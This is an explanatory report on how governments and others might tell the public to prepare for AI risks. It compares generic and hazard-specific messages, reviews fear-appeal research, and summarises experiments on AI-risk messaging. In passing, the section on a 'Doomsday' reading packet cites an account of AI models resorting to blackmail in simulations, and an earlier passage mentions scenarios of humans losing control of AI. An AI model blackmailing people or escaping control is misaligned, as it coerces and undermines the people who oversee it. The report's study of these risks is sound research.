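# Telling the Public to Prepare for Advanced AI Risks: Generic and Hazard-Specific Messages

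## What a preparedness message says, and why AI is hard to prepare for

A preparedness message asks the public to act before an emergency, for example by storing water or agreeing on a place to meet. A warning, by contrast, tells people that an emergency is under way. Governments have long sent preparedness messages about storms, floods and terrorism, and they now mention AI too, usually as one cause among several. When the British government's "Be Ready" campaign told households in October 2026 to keep three days of supplies, The Straits Times, in *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026), described the threats facing the country as ranging from bad weather to AI and hostile activity by Russia and Iran. AI companies and campaign groups also tell the public about danger from AI, but little of what they publish resembles a government checklist.

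### Naming the hazard, recommending the action

Anyone writing about a danger for the public must decide whether to name a hazard and, separately, whether to recommend an action. These two choices give four types of message.

| | Recommends an action | Recommends no action |
|---|---|---|
| **Names no hazard** | "Keep a three-day kit for any emergency" | "The threat level has gone up" |
| **Names a hazard** | "Agree a family password against cloned voices" | "AI could cause human extinction" |

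A *generic message* names no hazard, or lists several only as examples, and treats them all alike. A *hazard-specific message* names one hazard and explains how it would reach the person addressed. For example, a message about voice cloning might explain that a fraudster could phone you, sound exactly like your daughter, and ask for money. The *protective-action recommendation* is the part of a message that tells people what to do and, where it matters, when, where and how to do it. A *threat-only message* raises a danger but recommends nothing that its audience can do. Threat-only messages are not strictly preparedness messages, but they reach the same people and compete for their attention.

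Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. On 30 April 2026 British analysts raised the terrorism threat level from "substantial" to "severe", which means that an attack is highly likely. The UK government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) names terrorism and tells the public to stay "alert but not alarmed", report anything that doesn't feel right, and call 999 in an emergency. But those actions mostly help the police find an attacker, and the announcement doesn't explain how to stay safe in a crowded street.

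The extinction example comes from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names a hazard but doesn't explain how the hazard would reach people, so it is not hazard-specific. It would be unfair to judge it as household advice, because the Center, a US campaign and research group, published it to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

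Critics use "generic" for two different faults. "Store nine litres of water per person" gives an exact action but is vague about the hazard. "AI scams are rising, so stay vigilant" names the hazard but is vague about what to do. These faults may well have different effects. A person who doesn't know what the water is for may not store it, or may store it and miss the one step that a particular hazard calls for. A person who knows exactly what to fear but not what to do about it may become anxious or stop listening, as several theories of fear predict.

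Reforms to public warnings tend to change the description of the threat and the protective advice together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded terrorism levels with a new alert system. According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would summarise the threat, list steps people could take to protect themselves, and carry an end date. Even if the public responded better to the new alerts, that alone wouldn't show whether the fuller account of the threat or the protective steps had made the difference.

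### The all-hazards approach

The best case for leaving the hazard out comes from emergency management. The *all-hazards approach* means preparing for effects that many emergencies share, such as loss of power or water. Nobody can predict which emergency will come next, and the 2026 edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious dangers, contains 95 of them. But a storm, a failed cable and a hacked control room can all leave a household without power, water or a phone signal, so supplies that cover those few effects will cover many causes. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls these shared effects "common consequences", for which the country prepares whatever the cause. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA, went further on a web page archived in 2004, where it told families and businesses that preparing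 for one disaster is the same as preparing for any other.

Planners themselves separate the tasks that hazards share from those specific to each hazard. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) tells local officials to put shared tasks in a base plan. Floods, wildfires and chemical releases can all force an evacuation, and the general tasks of moving and sheltering people are the same each time. Officials then add annexes for particular hazards, including cyber incidents and power outages. Fraunhofer's *All Hazards* reproduces a similar definition of the approach from the Australian state of Queensland, which uses one set of management arrangements for all hazards but recognizes that specific counter-measures often vary. Some household advice makes the same distinction. *Be Informed*, from Clayton County, Georgia, explains that an emergency kit and a family communications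 plan are useful in accidents, natural disasters and terrorism alike, while the choice between sheltering and leaving depends on the emergency.

So a generic household message is roughly the base plan without its annexes. Leaving them out may be sensible, since few people will read them, but the loss depends on how much of the danger they would have dealt with. The all-hazards approach also does not require a generic message. The British guide works through six named scenarios, from a pandemic to major flooding, to build readiness for any emergency.

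### Why AI fits badly

The annexes matter a good deal here because AI affects people through other hazards. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life and can make sudden emergencies more likely or worse. It links AI to cyberattack, fraud, organised crime, disinformation and the design of biological weapons, and to inequality through lost jobs.

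The common-consequences argument applies to only some of those hazards. Some could cut off power or water, as other disasters do. If attackers shut down a water company, stored water helps whether or not they used AI. But household supplies don't protect against fraud, which can empty a bank account while the utilities are still working. Tinned food also does little for a clerk whose job has been automated. Savings or a new skill would be more useful, but they take much longer to build up than a stock of food. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios*, a forum post about whether earthquake-style preparation carries over to AI, gives the tornado safe-room as an example of preparation that is specific to one disaster. A password to guard against cloned voices is specific in the same way.

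The timing and probability of AI risks are also harder to estimate than those of a flood, for which officials can at least attempt a number. The National Risk Register rates the likelihood of accidents and natural events over the next five years, and of deliberate attacks over the next two, because malicious threats change faster. The government judged that probabilistic assessment works less well for chronic risks and used scenarios and expert workshops instead, so households have no figure for AI to compare with their flood risk. Experts disagree about the worst outcomes, and the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people who raise the subject to admit their own uncertainty. An American terrorism alert has an end date, but a message about AI can hardly have one, so people who act on it must stay ready indefinitely and keep replacing supplies such as batteries.

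Households can do nothing to prepare for some outcomes. Stored supplies would not help, for example, if humans lost control of AI. The security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026, in a written answer published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a separate government register of AI risks includes such scenarios.

Ben Norman (2026) argues in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* that preparation is worthwhile only in the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but people can still do something for themselves. It is pointless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life goes on much as normal. The most likely examples of the messy middle are AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. Norman would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on cheap, broadly useful measures that don't depend on guessing what will happen, and would then turn to preventing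 the bad outcomes. This is all-hazards reasoning, though Norman reached it by starting with AI.

For the worst outcomes, the only action left to the public is political. The Center for AI Safety suggests that worried people write to their elected representatives, and cautions that raising the danger without any source of hope leaves listeners hopeless. A message that recommends such a letter isn't threat-only, since most people can write one. But writing a letter isn't household preparation, so a study that counted only kits and passwords would miss the message's effect.

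### One danger, four messages

An attack on the electricity supply lies in Norman's middle ground. The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* notes that Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power. The government still rates one as highly unlikely, but it rates the consequences as catastrophic. Homes without a generator would lose power instantly, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail too. An earlier edition of the register put the chance of such a failure at 1–5% and gave a cyberattack as one possible cause, The Record reported. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, disclosed that it had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly. AI makes cyberattacks faster to launch and enables less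 skilled people to carry them out.

Suppose that a government wants to say something to the public about this. It could publish a generic checklist:

> Emergencies can interrupt the services you rely on. Keep three days of drinking water and food that needs no cooking, with a torch, a battery radio and some cash.

A reader could do all of that by the weekend, and nearly all of it would be useful in a blackout. International Business Times UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a longer version, the "Be Ready" checklist. But the reader doesn't know why cash is on the list, and may well leave it off.

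Or the government could announce a level:

> We have raised the national threat level to severe. Please remain vigilant.

A general warning about AI gives readers nothing in particular to do. Some will check the news. Others will remember the last terrorism alert and look for unattended bags, which will not protect them if someone hacks a substation.

It could describe the danger and stop there:

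> Attackers can use AI to break into the computers that control the electricity grid. A successful attack could cut off your power without warning.

The reader now knows what might happen and how, but in effect has to write the protective-action recommendation themselves. A resourceful person would think of a torch, but fewer would think of water, because it isn't obvious to anyone who hasn't lived through a long outage that tap water depends on the power grid.

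Or it could add what to do:

> Attackers can use AI to break into the computers that control the electricity grid. They could cut off your power without warning, and taps, phones and card payments may fail soon after. This week, store nine litres of drinking water for each person and three days of food that needs no cooking, and keep a torch, a battery radio and some cash where you can find them in the dark. If anyone at home depends on powered medical equipment, ask to join the Priority Services Register, so your supplier knows.

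This reader can do everything on the checklist, knows the reason for most of it, and has one more step to take that could matter a great deal in a few homes. But the message is long, and a reader who finds an AI attack far-fetched may dismiss all of it. The plain checklist might have persuaded the same person to prepare, if only for winter storms.

Households need the same supplies for a blackout whether attackers caused it with AI or a voltage surge caused it, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025. If mentioning AI in a blackout message makes a difference, it does so through what people believe and feel. It may hold their attention, frighten them, or make them scoff. With cloned voices, AI is the whole reason for the recommended action, because people can no longer reliably tell who is calling from the voice alone. Findings about one kind of message may therefore not apply to the other.

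Comparing the checklist with the full grid message comes close to isolating the effect of naming the hazard, since the two recommend nearly the same actions. The bare description of an attack is a less informative comparison because it differs from the checklist both in naming the hazard and in the actions it recommends.

### What developers tell the public

In 2026 some people concerned with AI risk complained that developers publicise what their systems can do far more than they prepare the public for what may go wrong. They argued that even the companies' risk reports are strategic documents for regulators, partners and governments, and that people outside the field learn little from them. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies should disclose new capabilities sooner after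 noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare.

The companies do speak publicly about AI risks, however. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*, reports that senior figures at OpenAI argued in April that governments, businesses and the public need to prepare for economic and social disruption. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that in a single week in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, even complains that the industry floods public debate with possible future risks.

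Both complaints can be right. A call for regulation describes a danger but gives households no protective action, so to them it is a threat-only message. Measures of corporate openness don't capture this gap, because a company could discuss extreme risks frankly without ever telling anyone what to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), for instance, records how frankly each developer discusses extreme risks. It notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI leaves them out of its corporate communications, although its chief scientist signed a statement on catastrophic risk.

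Amodei has denied that such warnings are the main reason for the public's poor opinion of AI. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he attributed it to a distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but if it is correct, the same message may have different effects depending on who sends it.

Generic messages might lead people to prepare in ways that would help, or they might mainly make people anxious and leave them with a job that belonged to someone else. Four outcomes help show which happens: what people actually do (rather than what they intend to do), how anxious they become, whether they trust the sender, and whom they hold responsible for their safety (themselves, the state or the company that built the system). A message can succeed on one of these and fail on another. For example, the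 three-day checklist might get many people to stock up on supplies but also convince people that the government has given up on protecting the grid.

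## Fear appeals: the theories and what experiments found

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a danger and, usually, a way to avoid it. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on subjects like smoking, safe sex and cancer screening, and their findings are relevant to any message that names a hazard. The full grid message in the previous section is a fear appeal with a recommendation, while the bare description of the attack is a fear appeal without one. The plain checklist isn't a fear appeal because it describes no danger, so any conclusions about it from this research must rest mostly on theory.

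### Two models of fear

Ronald Rogers proposed *protection motivation theory* in 1975. His first version covered how bad a danger is, how likely it is, and whether the recommended action works. In 1983 he added people's confidence in their ability to act and the drawbacks of acting. *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment on computer warnings, describes the revised theory as two appraisals. People first appraise the threat. Its severity, their vulnerability to it and the fear it arouses must together outweigh the rewards of carrying on as before. They then appraise how well they could cope. *Response efficacy* (the belief that the recommended action works) and *self-efficacy* (the belief that one can carry it out) must together outweigh the drawbacks of the action. If both conditions are met, people become motivated to protect themselves, and that motivation leads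 to action.

In the message about a daughter's cloned voice, the threat looks severe if the parent has savings to lose, and the parent feels vulnerable if the daughter posts videos of herself online. But doing nothing avoids an awkward conversation about passwords. The parent also has to believe that a password would stop a fraudster and that the family would remember it in a panic. Agreeing on a password takes little effort, so on Rogers's account this message has a good chance of persuading the parent.

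Kim Witte's *extended parallel process model* (1992) has most of the same components but puts them in a strict order. An open textbook chapter, *Fear Appeals*, illustrates it with icy pavements on a university campus, where the recommended action is to wear ice cleats. A student who thinks the ice is harmless, or who never walks that way, gives the message no further thought, which Witte calls *no response*. A student who takes the ice seriously then asks whether cleats work and whether getting and wearing them is realistic. If so, the student buys cleats, which is *danger control*. If not, the student is still afraid and deals with the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the university is exaggerating. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives another example of this last response, called *fear control*, in which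 drivers persuade themselves that they can text safely.

Both models imply that frightening people who see no way out won't get them to act. Witte's says more about what they do instead.

A threat-only message raises perceived threat but not perceived efficacy, so its effect depends on what readers already believe. Someone who keeps a torch and bottled water may check the batteries after reading that attackers can use AI to break into the grid. Under Witte's model, someone who believes the message but has no idea what to do will turn to fear control. A statement that AI could cause human extinction may get no response from people who find the idea remote, but it may trigger fear control in those who don't.

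On Witte's model, most readers of a generic kit message would stop processing it at the first step, because nothing has made them feel threatened. A list of supplies raises self-efficacy and reduces the effort of preparing, but it can't do much for response efficacy, because readers can't judge whether a torch would help without knowing what the danger is. Both models therefore suggest that people will ignore a generic checklist rather than become anxious about it. The exception is that a sudden government instruction to store three days of water may itself alarm people, who would then have a remedy for a danger they must guess at.

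### How large the effect is

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of fear appeals, pooling 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and a comparison group saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

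Researchers compute d by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that about 61% of the people shown the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average. If the appeal had no effect, 50% would. Under the formula Tannenbaum's team used to convert yes-or-no outcomes into d, the same d means that if 10% of people would act without the appeal, about 16% would act after seeing it.

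Dolores Albarracín, a member of the research team, called the change "significant though small" in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), but added that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. That doubling is hard to reconcile with an effect size of 0.29, which is the safer estimate for planning.

In the 71 samples where experimenters asked people how afraid they were, fear appeals raised fear by d = 1.00, more than three times their effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The gap is extreme for driving. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, reports a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid. Yet the 27 samples on driving safety in Tannenbaum's collection show an average effect on those outcomes of only 0.11, which could easily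 be due to chance. So a message can frighten people a lot and change very little of what they think or do. The fear ratings were taken at the time, though, so they can't show whether anyone was still anxious a week later.

Within the collection, appeals for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, worked about twice as well (0.43) as appeals for a repeated one, such as regular exercise (0.21). Among preparedness measures, agreeing on a family password is close to a one-time action, but staying vigilant and replacing batteries are not. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening version did no better than the middle one (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24).

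Tannenbaum and colleagues also separated how *severe* a message made the danger look from how *susceptible* it made readers feel. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both had a clearer effect on behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Because the intervals overlap, this is only weak evidence that explaining how a hazard would reach the reader works better than describing only how terrible it would be, as one-sentence statements about extinction do.

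The specificity of the recommendation made no detectable difference. Appeals with a single specific target, such as signing up for a training session, had an effect of 0.30, and those with several vague ones, such as eating better and exercising more, had an effect of 0.26. For generic messages, this is evidence only about how precisely to describe the action. All of these studies tested messages designed to frighten people about a danger, so they can't show whether naming the hazard matters.

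Most of these findings come from comparing sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that appeals for one-time actions may differ from appeals for repeated ones in ways other than how often people have to act.

### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Researchers disagree most about whether a fear appeal needs to offer a remedy. Institutions also disagree about fear appeals in general. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

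Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with high-efficacy messages and provoked the most defensive reactions when paired with low-efficacy ones, as Witte's model predicts. But they counted a message as high in efficacy if it reassured readers either that the action works or that they can do it, so their analysis could not show whether people need both reassurances.

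Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed the field's inconsistent results on flawed methods. They kept only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, with different people seeing each of the four combinations of high and low, and that measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

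For a government checklist, the effect of efficacy under high threat (0.71) matters more than the effect people usually cite, that of threat under high efficacy (0.31). If efficacy only works on people who feel threatened, telling the public how to prepare without saying what for will achieve little. This is probably the closest the fear-appeal literature comes to showing that a preparedness message should name its hazard, but it rests on only six experiments.

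Tannenbaum's team distinguished between the claim that fear appeals without an efficacy statement backfire, pushing people away from the recommended action, and the claim that they only work less well. The average effect was 0.43 in the 92 samples where the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 samples where it didn't. These effects mean that about 67% and 58% of people who received the messages, respectively, scored above the comparison group's average. The team concluded that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, and found no circumstances in which they backfire.

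Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, agreed, and set out both teams' results by outcome:

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | d with efficacy | d without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Intentions | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Behaviour | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
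| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour (six studies) | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

The rows on behaviour are less reassuring than Brewer's team suggested. Neither meta-analysis found that fear without efficacy had an effect clearly different from zero, and their best estimates point in opposite directions. *Reactions to threatening health messages*, which Peters co-wrote, describes the negative estimate as "almost significant". On these figures, nobody has shown that threat-only messages either get people to act or backfire.

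The argument peaked in 2018, when Gerjo Kok and colleagues criticized what they saw as a false belief in the effectiveness of fear appeals, including the frightening pictures that many countries require on cigarette packs. According to Malouff's (2018) summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, their main reason was that no convincing experiment showed fear appeals working on people who lacked high self-efficacy. Several groups replied, including White and Albarracín (2018) in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*.

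Brewer and colleagues gave the most concrete reply with a trial of 2,149 adult smokers in two US cities. They randomly assigned the smokers to have either pictorial warnings or the existing US warnings on their packs for four weeks. Smokers with the pictures gave up more cigarettes, made more attempts to quit and were more likely to quit for a week or longer, although the packs carried no quitline number or other efficacy message.

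This trial is good evidence that fear can change behaviour without an efficacy message, but it's a poor guide to announcements about AI. Someone who smokes a pack a day would have seen the warning about 600 times over the trial, each time with a cigarette within reach. Most people see a government announcement far less often, and rarely when they could act on it. A smoker also hardly needs a protective-action recommendation, since a picture of what smoking does implies that one should stop. The news that attackers can use AI doesn't imply any action so obvious. The pictures worked by arousing fear, disgust and sadness, without changing how risky the smokers thought smoking was. This fits neither Rogers's nor Witte's model very well.

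Part of the dispute may come from how experimenters created low efficacy. Some of them actively discouraged people. In an experiment by Smalec and Klingle on seeking help for bulimia, one version of the message included the line "I know it's not going to be easy for you." In Tannenbaum's data, that version had an effect of −0.60 and the encouraging version had an effect of 1.40, each based on only 22 people. Threat-only messages about AI usually leave open whether anything will work, and Witte and Allen thought that people then fall back on past experience and prior beliefs. Smokers have plenty of both, but few people have any experience of protecting themselves from AI, so many may assume that they can't.

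Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguished appeals that discourage people about the recommended action from those that don't address its effectiveness or difficulty. Even the discouraging appeals didn't, on average, move people away from the action. The effect was 0.23 for messages that cast doubt on whether the action works and 0.09 for those that stressed how hard it is, though few studies had tested either. This counts against the strong version of the backfire claim.

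Their main result came from pooling 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals that explained that the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they were able to do it made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). That contradicts both models, in which people need to believe both that the action works and that they can do it. But only one paper in the set had varied self-efficacy on its own, a 1987 exercise experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, and its results fit no theory well. By Tannenbaum's figures, its fear appeal with no efficacy message had the largest effect of the four versions.

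Sheeran and colleagues (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, reached a different answer. Raising people's sense of risk had only small effects by itself. The largest effects, 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour, came when response efficacy and self-efficacy rose too. The two findings can be reconciled because Sheeran's team sorted studies by whether people's beliefs changed, whereas Bigsby and Albarracín sorted them by what the message contained. Writing "this is easy" in a leaflet may not convince anyone that it is. The effect on behaviour was also less than half the effect on intentions, so studies that measure only intentions may overstate how much a message changes what people do.

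The dispute continues, and *Appeals* (2022), an entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Health Communication*, still concludes that fear appeals work only when perceived efficacy is high. The two sides disagree less in practice, because Brewer and colleagues agreed with Kok's group that messages about self-efficacy should accompany frightening ones whenever possible. The dispute matters most when the sender has no remedy to offer, as with the worst outcomes from AI.

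If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, the easiest way to improve a kit message is to explain why each item works. "Store water, because taps can fail soon after the power does" gives a reason without mentioning AI, hackers or any other cause of the outage. A government could therefore keep its all-hazards approach and still convey response efficacy by naming the effect that the supplies protect against. Nobody has tested such a message against the full grid message.

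### How far this carries over to AI

These experiments are of limited help to a government that wants ordinary households to keep supplies ready for years. About four fifths of the samples in both Tannenbaum's collection and Bigsby and Albarracín's dealt with health. University students made up 145 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples. The experimenters measured the outcome on the same day as the message in 194 of the 244 samples whose timing Tannenbaum's team could classify.

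The danger from AI also differs from that of smoking. Smokers know the danger, scientists agree about it, and quitting protects the person who quits. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and few have experienced the larger harms. Writing to an elected representative about the worst outcomes is easy, so self-efficacy may be high, but people can doubt that one letter will make a difference. Neither model was built around who sends a message or what the neighbours are doing, but the protective action decision model, which disaster researchers use, includes both.

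The environment is the subject closest to AI risk with enough experiments to pool. Tannenbaum's team found an average effect of 0.24 in 13 samples on environmental and social issues. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded attitudes as an outcome, found 0.06 in 11 comparisons. An effect of 0.06 would put about 52% of people above the comparison group's average, barely more than the 50% expected with no effect. The two sets of studies differ, but the gap suggests that fear of a shared danger changes opinions more than plans.

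A much larger climate experiment, published by Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, had similar results. It tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one meant to arouse negative emotions about climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any of the others. The largest increase in belief in climate change was only 2.3%, and it came from a different message, one that made climate change feel closer to people's own lives. The researchers also gave people a dull number-checking task that earned real trees for sustained effort. None of the eleven made people work harder at it, and several made them work less. These results may satisfy a campaigner who wants attention, but a campaign for preparedness needs people to do more than share alarming posts.

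Covid was another new and collective danger. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, researchers gave women from the general community articles that varied in threat and in efficacy. The threatening article didn't strengthen intentions to follow protective measures, though the researchers had expected it to, most of all when it also built up efficacy. The women may already have been about as frightened as an article could make them, which wouldn't be true of most AI hazards.

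Newer reviews address narrower questions and still provide little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and tetanus vaccine uptake did not differ between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without.

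Warnings about a disputed danger may make some people angry instead of afraid. *Reactance* is psychologists' term for the resentment people feel when they think a message is pressuring them. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses, links both anger (r = −0.23) and negative thoughts about a message (r = −0.18) to weaker persuasion. Reactance did not differ between messages about what people stood to lose and messages about what they stood to gain, so talk of losses doesn't seem to be what annoys people. Somebody who suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit could resent even a mildly worded message. Experiments with frightening and hopeful articles about AI can test this more directly.

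Computer security is closer to the everyday harms of AI. Van Bavel and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2019 with 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some saw a threat message about what could go wrong, and others a coping message about how to stay safe. Bigsby and Albarracín quote the coping message, which told people that they could "easily minimize" the chance of a cyberattack by choosing safe connections, logging out and using secure passwords. Both messages led people to behave more safely, but the coping message had a larger effect, and adding the threat message did not increase it.

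That result seems to conflict with the six studies in which efficacy had an effect only under high threat. The most likely explanation is that people already worry about hackers, so they only need to know what to do. If so, a generic checklist should work best on people who already have some emergency in mind, such as last winter's power cut, and worst for hazards people have never considered. For many people, those will include a cloned voice or an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

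## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers and campaigners have tested messages about AI since at least 2023, mostly to find out whether warnings of catastrophe persuade people. Most of these messages describe a threat without recommending an action. The rest recommend political actions, such as supporting a regulator or signing a petition.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Alexia Georgiadis ran an early test in 2023 for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that aims to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The group's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next century, read an article or watched a video, such as one of Elon Musk's warnings, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also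 listed events that could wipe out humanity, and afterwards an average of 40% of them moved AI up the list or added it.

Every participant saw a warning, so Georgiadis couldn't separate the warning's effect from the effect of answering the same question twice. People who have just watched a video about extinction can also guess how the experimenter expects their answer to change.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports smaller and less consistent changes. In the main round of this informal poll, 500 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of them raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. One of the eleven was a decoy, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music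 production, and people rated it the third most compelling. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst. Outside an experiment, people who hear that AI may kill everyone usually also hear someone dispute it. In an earlier round that printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after an hour on the case that advanced AI threatens human survival. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then put objections to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5%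 to 56.9%, about the same shift as among Georgiadis's participants. The mean rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean estimate on arrival was 50.5%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote both it and the book. The study is fair evidence that newcomers in a receptive audience become more convinced, but not that the public would.

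How large the effect appears also depends on how researchers ask about it. In *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's pilot experiment, people spent about three minutes on educational material and then reported whether it had made them more concerned.

| How the change was measured | Study | Share who became more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People's own report afterwards | *Effective AI Outreach* | 79% |
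| Lists of possible causes of extinction, before and after | Existential Risk Observatory | 40% |
| Probability estimates, before and after | Kestin and Soares | 33% |
| Probability estimates, before and after | AI Impacts | 20% |

The materials and audiences also differed, and the Harvard audience had less room to shift its views. Still, it seems unlikely that three minutes of reading changed more than twice as many minds as an hour with the author. People probably tend to say yes when asked whether a text affected them.

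Better evidence comes from an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms ("the model thinks") changes how people see it. They found little sign that it does. To check that their method could detect a change, they randomly assigned some American participants to read a "Doomsday" packet, and analysed 97 of these readers in a total sample of 815. The seven- or eight-page packet contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. The other participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems.

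On a five-point scale, the Doomsday readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40, while the neutral groups' ratings rose by between 0.05 and 0.13. The Doomsday readers also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe (down 0.32), whereas the other groups gained some. The score for worry about humans losing control of AI fell by 0.14 among the Doomsday readers and by between 0.29 and 0.75 in the neutral groups, but Hou's team used different questions before and after. Compared with the neutral groups, the Doomsday readers ended up more worried, though the team tested only the change within the Doomsday group.

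The most interesting result for preparedness is the loss of confidence in testing. The packet made the threat look worse and one of the main remedies look weaker, a combination that leads to fear control in Witte's model.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from harm that AI already does, for example through biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim in 2024 on 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*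 so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The catastrophic headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently weaken concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only hint of distraction. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction. People in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

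The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts this as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals. It leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention, a question that a survey of the public can't settle.

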